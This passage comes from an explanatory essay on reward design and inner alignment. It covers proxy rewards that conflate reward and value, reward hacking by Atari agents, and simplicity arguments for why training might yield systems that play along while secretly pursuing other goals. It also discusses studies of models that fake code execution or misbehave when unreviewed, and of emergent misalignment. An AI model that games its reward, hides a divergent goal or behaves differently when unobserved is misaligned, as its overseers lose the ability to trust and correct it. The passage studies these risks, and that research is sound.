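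Researchers also continue to search for rewards automatically. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, had a language model write reward functions for 17 simulated robot-control tasks and revise them according to how well the trained robots performed. They note that direct measures of success are often too sparse for a robot to learn from. *R^2E* (2026) presents a system that combines and mutates the most successful reward functions. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), simulated animals inherit the weights of their rewards and then learn with small neural networks. These projects show that the optimal reward problem still arises with neural networks, but none was designed to measure how the gain changes as an agent's limits go from severe to negligible. The evidence that the gain peaks at intermediate limits still comes mainly from the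 older, smaller agents.

### Performance outside the tuning conditions

The gains depend on a search that repeatedly evaluates rewards against the designer's objective. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) used CartPole, a task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and added a reward for imitating a poor strategy to the original reward. An agent that pursued the plain sum of the two scored about 9, compared with about 475 when an outer optimiser adjusted the mixture according to the original reward.

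Sorg and colleagues mostly measured their agents in the same environment where they had tuned the reward. The main exception is the swap between the Dark Room and Windy, but these share a grid-world design, and the same model fails in both. In the planning-depth experiment, they tuned a new reward at every depth, so they did not measure how a bird would perform if its planning improved from 3 steps to 8 while its reward stayed the same. Such a bird could see every worm, but it would still have a reason to wander off to places it had not visited recently.

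The experiments also do not show that training would find these rewards unaided. The researchers chose the recency and model-error terms because they knew what was wrong with each agent, and the search only had to set two or three weights. A base optimiser that starts from random parameters has to find both the useful proxy and its weight.

In the fishing experiment, Sorg compared an agent whose reward was the best one for a life of 25,000 steps with an agent whose reward was the best for 26,000. The first agent soon found the worms and stayed there, earning the designer 0.04 per step. The second took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, and its total overtook the first agent's at around step 26,000. If both agents live longer than that, the first falls further behind with every step, because its reward still penalizes fish.

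## What is lost when a means is pursued as an end?

In the fishing experiment, the agent that lived longer than its reward was suited to kept eating worms, which its designer still valued a little. The loss can be far worse. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct an environment in which an agent with a slightly wrong reward earns the lowest possible score.

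The paper studies the error of treating a means as an end. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant would serve her better by finding a healthier ice cream than by cooking more vegetables.

### Reward and value

The reward r(s) of a state s is what the state is worth in itself. Its value V*(s) also includes what the state leads to. A train ticket is worth nothing in itself, but it has a high value for someone who wants to get home. Marklund and colleagues define value as

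V*(s) = limit as γ → 1 of E[Σ over t of γ^t · (r(s_t) − r*)], starting from s

Here r* is the highest average reward per step that any policy can achieve, and E is the average when the agent follows the best policy from s onwards. Taking γ to 1 makes later rewards count in full. Value therefore measures how far ahead of the long-run average an agent gets by starting in s.

A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if

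c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect how it ranks policies. β is the degree of conflation. At β = 0.1, the proxy mixes nine parts reward with one part value, and at β = 1 it consists entirely of value.

### Three states

The environment has a common state with reward 0, an instrumental state with reward −1 and a terminal state with a large reward M. In the common and instrumental states, the agent can either move or stay indefinitely. A move from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A move from the instrumental state always leads to the terminal state, from which the agent always returns to the common state.

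Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step, and no policy does better.

Now suppose the agent pursues a proxy that gives a reward of 1 in the instrumental state instead of −1 and is correct everywhere else. Under this proxy, the full cycle yields 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.206 per step, while staying in the instrumental state yields 1 per step. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to reach the instrumental state and stay there. That policy's true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible, whereas never leaving the common state would yield 0.

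The proxy is off by 2 points in one state, on a scale from −1 to 20. This small error has a large effect because the agent can spend all its time in the instrumental state, where an error counts in full at every step. The agent can spend at most one step in 102 in the terminal state, so the reward of 20 contributes at most about 0.196 per step.

This proxy has a β of about 0.10, but the best policy for the proxy already changes when β passes about 0.061. At β = 0.060 the agent still follows the intended cycle and earns 0.186 per step, and at β = 0.062 it stays in the instrumental state and earns −1 per step. A small amount of conflation is enough because the instrumental state has a value of about 18.6 relative to the common state, so a small share of that value outweighs its reward of −1.

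Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this result to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises a proxy with at least that much conflation earns an average true reward of exactly −1. This is because the critical β is roughly 1/M + ε, which shrinks towards zero as M grows and ε falls. The 1/M term is the share of value needed to cancel the penalty for being in the instrumental state, and ε is the further share needed to make staying there more attractive than the cycle.

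The proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β², so M must exceed 900 when β = 0.1. These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary, since the same outcome occurs in the example with M = 20.

### Where a small error does great damage

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make this environment so sensitive. Some states offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Other states have a high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them as often as it chooses.

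Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in Atari games, in an earlier study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues whose agents learned their rewards from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Finishing the level ends the game, so an agent can collect the reward for finishing only once, but it can stand on the ladder indefinitely. The trained agent received learned reward for being near the top of the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung. In *Private Eye*, an agent kept moving left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without scoring in the game. Sometimes it jumped and just missed the suspect, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate error, a reward for almost catching him.

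They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute at first and then for longer. An AI therapist that valued short periods of abstinence for their own sake could keep asking for them and never build up to a cure, because a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop.

Conflation can easily arise when engineers fit a reward to human choices. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and engineers fit the reward on the assumption that people judge only what happens within each clip. But people often prefer the clip that ends in a more promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip covers a single step and people judge positions by their true value, the fitted reward is V* plus a constant, so β = 1. The proof assumes unlimited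 data and comparisons that link all the states. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

Theorem 1 covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work and expect learned rewards in real settings will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### From a supplied reward to a learned objective

The theorem concerns an agent that perfectly maximises a supplied reward. Applying it to an objective that arises inside a trained system is an inference, and such an objective is also subject to selection. If the base objective is the true reward, a system that stayed in the instrumental state during training would average −1, and the base optimiser would select against it, so a conflated objective can survive training only if it does little harm there.

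If the training environment always pushes the agent out of the instrumental state after one step, an agent that pursues the proxy behaves identically to one that pursues the true reward, and both earn an average true reward of 0.186. If a later environment lets agents stay in that state, the proxy agent's average falls to −1.

Limited planning can also hide the problem, and can even make the proxy the better goal. For example, an agent might look only one step ahead and choose the action with the highest expected reward at each step. If it pursues the true reward, trying to leave the common state offers only a small chance of losing 1 within that step, so it never leaves and averages 0. If it pursues the proxy, the same action offers a small chance of gaining 1, so it tries to leave. Once in the instrumental state, it moves on because moving on earns 20 and staying earns 1. It therefore completes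 the cycle and averages 0.186.

Looking two steps ahead reverses the result. An agent with the true reward now counts the 20 that comes after the penalty of 1, so it follows the cycle. An agent with the proxy reaches the instrumental state and compares two plans. Moving at once brings 20 and then 0, while staying for one step and then moving brings 1 and then 20, so it stays. It faces the same choice at every later step and always plans to move one step later, so it never moves and its average true reward is −1.

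One more step of planning thus turns the better goal into the worst possible one. A base optimiser could correct this only if training continued after the agent's planning had improved.

### Guidance that leaves the goal unchanged

A designer may still want to help a short-sighted agent, most obviously by adding a bonus for progress. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried this with an agent that steered a simulated bicycle towards a goal. Sorg explains that the agent rode in circles when they gave it a small bonus for riding in the right direction but no penalty for riding in the wrong direction.

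Potential-based shaping builds in the missing penalty. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A step from s to s′ then earns a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this bonus never changes which policies are optimal. The proof relies on cancellation. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

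γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero over a long life. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. It is the same for every policy, so it cannot favour one over another. A cyclist who rides in a circle returns to the same potential and gains nothing.

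In the three-state example, suppose the instrumental state has a potential of 2 and the other states have 0. (Here γ can be 1, because the leftover term stays bounded and so has no effect on a long-run average.) Entering the instrumental state now brings −1 + 2 = 1, exactly as it did under the proxy. But each further step there brings −1, because the potential no longer changes, and moving on brings 20 − 2 = 18. The table shows the average true reward per step for each goal:

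| What the agent pursues | Plans 1 step ahead | Plans 2 or more steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.186 |
| Proxy that pays 1 in the instrumental state | 0.186 | −1 |
| True reward plus the shaping bonus | 0.186 | 0.186 |

The shaping bonus helps the short-sighted agent as much as the proxy did. Unlike the proxy, it does no harm when the agent's planning improves, because it rewards the agent once for entering a promising state and penalizes it for leaving, whereas the proxy rewards every step the agent spends there.

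Even V*, which is disastrous as a reward in this environment, is safe as a potential. Marklund and colleagues cite a related result from Bradley Knox and colleagues about the advantage function, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. The exact advantage function preserves the optimal policies when used as a reward. This fits the 1999 theorem, because the advantage function equals, on average, the true reward plus a shaping bonus with Φ = V*. However, agents that maximised a learned approximation of the function did poorly in several tasks.

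Shaping can give an agent a belief instead of a goal. Sorg cites a proof by Eric Wiewiora that, for a large class of agents that learn estimates of future reward, a shaping bonus has the same effect as starting with different estimates. Q-learning agents, like those in the fishing experiment, belong to this class. The bonus makes such an agent more optimistic about some states at first, and experience can then correct the estimates.

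### Agents that are still learning

An agent that is new to an environment also needs a reason to explore. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the theory to this case by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history h, so that it can reflect what the agent has learned as well as where it is:

F(h_t) = γ·φ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

They prove that bonuses of this form, and no others, are guaranteed to preserve the best learning strategy.

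The researchers tested this result with an outer training process that shaped how a small neural network learns. The network had ten pulls on two slot machine arms, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%, without knowing which was which. They gave the outer process a bonus for pulls of whichever arm paid out first. The plain bonus produced networks that stuck with the first winning arm even when it was the bad one. Training went faster and still arrived at the best strategy when they used the same count as a potential.

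Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the more usual case, in which an agent learns a single policy. If the potential never falls during training and has an upper limit, then late enough in training, the policy that is best with the bonus is also nearly the best without it. The bonus eventually runs out because the potential can't keep rising.

The researchers ran their test on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car starts in a valley and has to build up momentum by first driving up the opposite slope. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. With a plain bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the distance as an ordinary potential was safe but did not help, possibly because the agent lost the bonus each time the car rolled back. The researchers then based the potential on the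 greatest distance reached so far in training, with some smoothing. The agent explored further, reached the goal sooner and did not exploit the bonus.

This guarantee would not cover the recency bonus that helped the foraging bird, because that bonus never runs out. But the hidden worm kept moving, so the bird had to keep exploring all its life, and a bonus that ran out would eventually have stopped helping it.

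### What a fixed goal can cost

Bonuses that preserve the optimal policy sometimes help less than bonuses that don't. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based shaping, which preserves the optimal policy, with ordinary bonuses for a humanoid robot. Shaping made learning only marginally faster, but it was much less sensitive to the size of the bonus and therefore easier to tune.

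Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found a clearer loss in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents rarely find any reward unless something encourages them to explore. They began with a standard bonus for unfamiliar situations, which is known to draw agents into needless danger in this game. They then tried several existing methods of converting the bonus into a form that preserves the optimal policy, such as taking back all the bonuses at the end of each episode or fading them out during training. None of the converted bonuses outperformed the original.

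Forbes and colleagues then designed a method that adjusts the bonus only when, according to the agent's estimates of future reward, it would change which actions are best. The adjusted bonus did better than the original. It may not have the potential-based form, which is necessary to guarantee that a bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. In a particular environment, other bonuses may also leave it unchanged.

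In these cases the agent learns more slowly. A fixed goal can also make an agent plan worse, however much it learns. Sorg points out that the shaping guarantee does not account for the agent's limits, and a limited agent may never reach the optimal policy that shaping preserves. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) therefore compares changing such an agent's reward with giving it better estimates of what lies beyond its plans.

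Chess programs have long used such estimates. A program that can't search to the end of the game stops after H moves and estimates how good the resulting position is. This estimate, L, is called leaf evaluation because the program applies it at the leaves of its tree of possible moves. A plan's score is the reward it collects over H moves plus γ^H·L(s_H).

If the designer uses L as a potential instead, the bonuses cancel as before, and the plan's score is lower by exactly L(s₀). Every plan the agent compares starts from s₀, so the ranking doesn't change. For the planners that Sorg and colleagues studied, potential-based shaping and leaf evaluation therefore produce the same behaviour.

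Sorg and colleagues prove that every leaf evaluation has an equivalent unrestricted reward, but some unrestricted rewards have no equivalent leaf evaluation. Suppose two routes reach the same square in the same number of steps, one of them passes close to a pit, and the designer's reward is zero along both. A leaf evaluation must score the routes equally because they end in the same place, but a reward can penalise the agent for going near the pit.

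This extra freedom is useless if the agent's only limit is how far ahead it plans. Such a planner behaves optimally at any depth if it evaluates each leaf position by its true value. So the birds that could see the worm but planned only a few steps ahead did not need a different goal, because accurate value estimates would have been enough once they had learned how the grid worked. But the designer would have had to supply those estimates for each arrangement of bird and worm, while the recency bonus required only a single weight.

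Leaf evaluation works less well when errors arise within the plan. Sorg and colleagues tested this in random 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits, where falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start and each move had a 20% chance of failing. The agent could not consider every possible outcome of an action, so it sampled two. This made its estimates noisy, and choosing the action with the highest estimate made it too optimistic. These errors build up as the agent plans further ahead. Even with perfect leaf evaluations, an agent that planned one step ahead did better than one that planned three. Agents with a tuned reward came close to optimal behaviour at every depth tested.

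The researchers found the same advantage with UCT, a widely used planner that tries out sequences of moves and averages the results. Its early attempts include many bad moves, which distort the averages. To isolate this problem, the researchers used mazes in which moves never failed. Tuned rewards again led to nearly optimal behaviour at every depth up to 15 steps, while leaf evaluations helped less as plans grew longer.

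These results qualify the earlier argument that there is good reason for training to store its conclusions, but not as goals. That argument holds if the agent's only limitation is that it can't see far enough ahead. If the agent makes mistakes within its plans, a base optimiser that selects on score may favour changing the agent's goal over giving it even the best possible estimates. But the changed goal need not preserve the optimal policy, so it may become harmful once the agent's planning improves.

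The advantage is less consistent in a larger problem. Sorg's thesis reports a test on Othello, in which UCT agents played a fixed opponent and scored the board with one weight for each of its 64 squares. Some agents used this score as a potential, so that only the final position of a plan mattered. Others collected it as a reward after every move in the plan. Collecting it after every move brought no benefit when the agents planned 2 moves ahead, but at 16 moves it worked better than any of the final-position evaluations. At 32 moves, the best agents of each kind did not differ significantly. Sorg suggests that the 100 sequences each agent tried per decision were too few for plans of that length, which badly distorted the estimates however the agent used the weights.

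## Is the intended objective longer to describe than its rivals?

Hubinger and colleagues argue, under the heading "Compression of the mesa-optimizer", that training may also favour a goal other than the base objective because that goal takes fewer bits or parameters to store. Many objectives would lead a system to behave well in training, but few of them match the base objective everywhere. If training tends to pick a short objective that works, it has far more pseudo-aligned candidates than robustly aligned ones. They therefore expect that, in most cases, several pseudo-aligned systems will be simpler than any robustly aligned one.

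The strength of this argument depends on how long the base objective is. There are 2ⁿ − 1 strings of fewer than n bits, so an objective that takes n bits to write down has at most that many shorter rivals. Suppose that one in a billion of those strings describes an objective that fits the training data. A base objective of 20 bits then has about 0.001 shorter rivals on average, so it probably has none. A base objective of 40 bits has about 1,100. (More varied training data would lower the share that fits.)

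Some base objectives may be short to describe. Carlsmith gives the example of getting gold coins within a single episode of training. He also cites a suggestion by Hubinger and others that accurately predicting the next word of a text is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, though he doesn't see why next-word prediction would be much simpler than seeking reward.

A shorter rival is not always much less faithful to the base objective, since it may be the base objective with one part missing. Suppose the base objective scores a cleaning robot on dust in every room and on mould in the cellar, but none of the training houses has a cellar. An objective that omits the mould is shorter and does just as well in training. A robot with that objective would still clean most houses properly.

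### The DNA bottleneck

Hubinger and colleagues expect the base objective to need an especially long description when a system can infer little from its inputs about how to achieve it. They think human evolution was such a case. Whatever natural selection builds into a brain has to be encoded in DNA, and early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. For them to care about spreading their genes, the genome would have had to specify an inborn model of DNA and of the many things that influence fitness. Goals concerning food or pain can have much shorter descriptions because they relate directly to sensory input.

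The bottleneck is much less severe for a language model. Gradient descent sets the weights of the finished network directly, whereas natural selection sets genes from which a brain must then grow. The training text also contains a lot of information about what people value. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger notes that language models know many facts about training processes because they have to predict text such as machine-learning papers. A network may therefore have already learned the concepts in a base objective because they helped it predict text.

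### One goal or many proxies?

Hubinger and colleagues published the compression argument online in June 2019, in *The Inner Alignment Problem*, and a reader questioned whether proxies would be shorter to describe than the intended objective. A varied environment probably calls for different proxies in different situations. Storing them all saves computation, but the system has to specify each one, along with rules for trading them off. The reader thought it would be rarer for one simple proxy to track a complex objective across many environments.

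Suppose the base objective takes 200 bits to describe, and each proxy takes 30, plus 10 to record when it applies and how much weight it carries. Four proxies then take 160 bits, less than the base objective, but six take 240.

The reader's main example was human values. Hubinger and colleagues had mentioned food and pain, but people also want high status and faithful partners, and these goals are far more complicated. The reader conceded that an inborn model of genetic fitness would have been complicated too.

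Hubinger replied that the base objective will very rarely be the simplest objective that produces good behaviour in training. Training covers a finite set of situations, and elsewhere a learned objective can favour anything. For the simplest fit to match the base objective exactly, the base objective would have to be simpler than every other candidate in an enormous space. He added that an objective can be simpler for the learned system than for the process that produced it. Food, pain and mating are fairly simple goals for a brain that can refer to its own senses, but they are very complex for evolution, which has no senses to refer to.

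The reader had chosen status and fidelity because they do not refer directly to the senses. A brain needs an elaborate model of its social surroundings to have a concept of status. Hubinger agreed, and said the goal must have been worth the extra complexity in this case. But he saw no reason to expect that giving up some simplicity will usually bring a system closer to the base objective.

The two were partly discussing different claims. The objection shows that a large collection of proxies may well take longer to describe than one general goal. Hubinger's reply covers every possible objective, and it holds if any one of them fits the data and is shorter than the base objective. The reply makes an exact match unlikely, but it does not show that the shortest fit is far from the base objective, and Hubinger allowed that training might get quite close. The distance matters because a robot that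 neglects mould in cellars and a robot that secretly wants gold coins both fail to match the base objective exactly, but with very different consequences.

### Three measures of length

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure simplicity. Hubinger's talk measures it by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity", because it involves rewriting the algorithm in a language such as Python. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it depends on the choice of language. Carlsmith says it is unclear whether the differences between languages matter when comparing goals.

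He often prefers to count the parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. This avoids the arbitrary choice of language, and parameters are a resource that gradient descent has to allocate. However, he leaves open how to count them, which would be difficult if the same parameters serve several purposes.

He also warns against using "simple" to mean "likely". If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be a murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but only because it covers more suspects. Similarly, the goals that would lead a system to play along in training might greatly outnumber the goals that match the base objective, even if none of them were shorter to describe. Hubinger makes both kinds of argument in his talk, first counting the possible systems of each design and then comparing the simplest objective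 that each design allows.

A third measure is the length of an objective's description given what the system already knows. This is the measure that matters if, as Hubinger assumes, every design needs the same world model and search procedure. Carlsmith objects that a system that has to reason about how to act as if it had the intended objective may need extra parameters to do so.

The choice of measure can change which goal is shorter to describe. Written as a program from scratch, both "eat sweet food" and "spread your genes" are long, because the program has to define food, sweetness and genes. For a brain connected to a tongue, "eat sweet food" is short. For someone who has studied biology, "spread your genes" is also short, because they already have the concept of a gene. But people acquired that concept long after natural selection had shaped their motives, so the genome could not use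 it.

### Pointing at a concept

A system whose world model contains a concept can pursue it without storing a second copy. Hubinger's talk describes how training might bring this about in an agent that collects gold coins. At first, a crude coin detector guides the agent's actions and sometimes makes mistakes. Meanwhile, the world model develops a more accurate concept of a gold coin, because planning requires one. The agent would score better if the accurate concept guided its actions, so gradient descent gradually strengthens a connection, or pointer, to that concept, and the old detector loses its influence.

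If a network can specify its goal by pointing to a concept it already has, a complex goal need not take many more parameters than a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic that finds beauty in what is imperfect, impermanent and incomplete. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a network has both concepts, it is not obvious why aiming at wabi-sabi should take more parameters than aiming at pleasure.

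If networks make simple concepts easier to look up, pointing to a simple concept might take fewer bits than pointing to a complex one. Carlsmith imagines a numbered database in which pleasure takes 23 parameters to represent and sits at location 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 parameters and sits at location 125,355. In binary, these locations take 4 and 17 bits. The pointers therefore differ by only 13 bits, although the concepts differ by almost 10,000 parameters.

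Even so, the base objective may not have the shortest pointer. Carlsmith supposes that it is at location 12,634, which takes 14 bits, while some goal that would lead a system to play along with training is between locations 1 and 100, which take at most 7. Pointing to that goal instead could save at least 7 bits. He thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument, though he doubts that anyone should rely heavily on pointers or databases as a model of a neural network.

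A pointer also has to distinguish the right concept from similar ones, and each distinction adds to its length. Hubinger gives the example of a system that should do what a certain person wants. The pointer might identify that person by name, by position in the company or by the chair the person is sitting in, and these descriptions could all pick out the same person for much of training. Even "the reward signal" might refer to a mathematical function or to the values held in some transistors.

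### How large is the saving?

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a concept and a pointer would take up in a network with a trillion parameters. For the concept, he assumes that at most 1% of the network represents concepts as complex as honesty, and that the network represents at least 10,000 of them. Ten billion parameters divided among 10,000 concepts gives a million parameters each, or one millionth of the network.

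For the pointer, he supposes that the world model contains 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts that could become goals. There are 2⁵⁰ different 50-bit labels, so an efficient scheme needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing at a typical concept uses at most 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the network.

A million parameters is an average, and honesty could take more, especially if the count includes the concepts of belief and speech that it depends on. The average would rise to ten million if concepts of this kind occupied 10% of the network, and fall to 20,000 if there were 500,000 of them, roughly the number of words in the dictionary that Carlsmith mentions. But even ten million parameters is only a hundred-thousandth of the network.

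A system may save nothing by leaving honesty out of its goal. Carlsmith points out that a system that pursues something else and plays along in training still has to understand what training rewards. If training rewards honesty, the system therefore needs the concept of honesty in its world model.

Doubling the number of concepts adds only one bit to the estimated length of the pointer. But a trillion parameters cannot store 10¹⁵ concepts separately, so most of them would have to be combinations of simpler ones. Choosing one of 10,000 basic concepts takes about 13.3 bits, so 50 bits are not quite enough to choose four. A goal such as following instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way combines at least five concepts, which would take about 66 bits, and it also needs rules for when they conflict. Unless the network already has a single concept for the whole combination, the pointer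 to this goal will be longer than Carlsmith's estimate. The reader's objection about collections of proxies therefore also applies to a base objective with many parts.

How much an extra 50 bits matters depends on why training favours short descriptions. The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other uses that raise the score. If this is the reason, the extra length matters very little, because 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly affect the score.

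Another possible reason is that randomly chosen parameters are more likely to produce simple functions, and that gradient descent inherits this bias. Carlsmith discusses a theoretical result known as the Levin bound, which he summarises as

p(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

Here p(f) is the probability that random parameters implement the function f, K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and c is a constant that does not depend on f. If the probability actually halved with every extra bit, a system whose description is 50 bits longer would be about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Even the 7-bit gap in the database example would make the system with the longer description 128 times less likely.

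The bound only sets a maximum, so it does not guarantee that a simple function is likely. Carlsmith suspects it may be little help in understanding neural networks in particular, because it seems to hold for any distribution over parameters. He gives more weight to experiments in which random networks tended to produce simple functions, as judged by a practical measure of compressibility. He does not assume that training selects systems in proportion to their simplicity. If it came close to doing so, a difference of a few dozen bits could decide which system is selected, even though those bits take up almost none of the network's capacity.

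If training selected very strongly for simplicity, and hydrogen happened to be the easiest thing to specify as a goal, training an agent to collect gold coins could produce an agent that wants to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions and notes that human goals have an intelligible connection to reproduction. Perhaps concepts that matter in training become easier to turn into goals. That would favour gold over hydrogen, but it would also favour the base objective.

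He adds that one common explanation for simplicity bias does not apply well to goals. A preference for simple patterns may help a network learn facts because real-world patterns tend to be simple, but goals usually have no corresponding fact to get right.

The compression argument is fairly strong when the system lacks a rich world model. The system would have to write out a complex base objective in full, that objective probably has many shorter rivals, and the system can drop any part of it that training does not test. If the system has a rich world model, it can point to the objective instead, and the argument supports only the claim that some rival may have a shorter pointer. Improving the world model further won't necessarily remove the difference in length, because it can make the rival easier to point to as well.

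### Measurements in language models

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), measures length given an existing network, though for tasks instead of goals. The researchers define the complexity of a task T as

C(T_δ | θ) = min over programs P of {length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ}

Description length here means the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ when it can use a model with weights θ. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or additional weights. The model itself and standard software libraries do not count towards the program's length.

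On a set of school mathematics problems, the tested models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the language model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long, raised it to 78.4%. If goals behave similarly, a rough version of the base objective could take few bits to specify and an accurate one far more.

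These figures are upper limits, because no procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest program. They are not estimates of a pointer's length, because a program may have to improve how the model solves problems as well as tell it what to do.

An experiment on hidden behaviours comes closer to measuring how many parameters a tendency requires. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of a behaviour but allowed only a random fraction of the trainable parameters to change. They expected a model to need fewer parameters for a behaviour it already had a hidden tendency to show.

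Kane and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, among other models. An earlier search by other researchers had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues attached a small set of extra weights to the model and let 5% of them change. The model's score for faking code execution reached 64% of the level it reached when all the extra weights could change. For anger and drug recommendations, the figure was 0%.

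Some behaviours might be harder to learn than others, so Kane and colleagues also compared models with different hidden behaviours. They built five versions of a smaller model, each of which misbehaved in its own way when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. In four of the five, changing 5% of the parameters brought out the model's own hidden behaviour about as fully as changing all of them. The same limit worked less well for the other versions' behaviours. The exception was a model trained to leave tasks unfinished, a behaviour that was hard for all five to learn.

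These results suggest that a model may need many trainable parameters to learn a behaviour even if it already has the relevant concept. Qwen has presumably learned what an angry outburst is, but it needed more parameters to produce one than to fake running code. Safety training might have suppressed anger and drug recommendations, but it is less likely to explain a result from Gemma3-27b-it. That model, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so readily from fewer parameters than it needed to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. The number of parameters needed to add a behaviour thus seems to depend on the model's existing tendencies as well as its knowledge. But the experiments measured fractions of trainable parameters rather than bits, and they do not show that any of these behaviours serves a goal.

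In some experiments, training favours a broad rule over a narrower one that fits the same data. Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one subject, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The examples fit both "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about medicine". The narrower rule needs an extra restriction, and the training data has no examples from other subjects to test it.

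The post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* explains that a model could be trained to give bad advice only about medicine by penalising changes in its behaviour on other subjects. The later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), reports that the general solution, in which the model is broadly misaligned, was measurably more stable and more efficient than this narrow one. A very small change can also produce broad misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues induced it with a single rank-1 adapter, a type of update that needs only 2,000 numbers to alter a 1,000 × 1,000 grid of weights.

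How widely a behaviour spreads may depend on what the model learned earlier. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial tasks with two variants each. The researchers varied how much of the second variant a model saw in pretraining, then briefly fine-tuned it on that variant of one task in one domain. For a hard task, the spread to other domains, relative to the effect in the trained domain, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as earlier exposure increased. For an easy task, it stayed at about 0.3.

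Emergent misalignment is also sensitive to details of the data that have little to do with the rule a model learns. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers produced broad misalignment with narrow training, and at first a handful of good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately. Most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response lengths in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could again push the models into and out of misalignment repeatedly.

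## How much data does it take for the accurate objective to win over a simpler one?

If two objectives fit the training data equally well, more data of the same kind will not remove the simpler one's advantage. But if the more complex one fits better, its advantage in fit grows with every example on which the two differ. Training can therefore favor a simple proxy until there is enough data for the accurate objective's better fit to outweigh its complexity. Learning theory gives a way to estimate where this switch occurs, and researchers have looked for it in small neural networks.

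### Bits for the rule and bits for the data

The minimum description length principle treats learning as compression. Suppose two people have the same list of questions, and one of them wants to send the other the answers. She can send a rule that predicts the answers, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. A simple rule is short but may need many corrections, while an elaborate one needs fewer corrections but takes longer to state. The principle recommends the rule that makes the whole message shortest. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the length of this two-part message as

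L(p) + Σ over examples of −log₂ p(y | x)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p, and p(y | x) is the probability the rule assigns to the right answer y for the question x. A right answer adds one bit to the message if the rule assigned it a probability of 50%, and about 0.0145 bits if the rule assigned it 99%.

Only the second part of the message grows with the number of examples. Suppose an accurate rule takes 50 more bits to describe than a simple one and saves 0.01 bits per example. The accurate rule gives the shorter message once there are more than 5,000 examples. The same calculation applies to objectives, because an objective takes some number of bits to describe and pursuing it leads to some average loss on the base objective.

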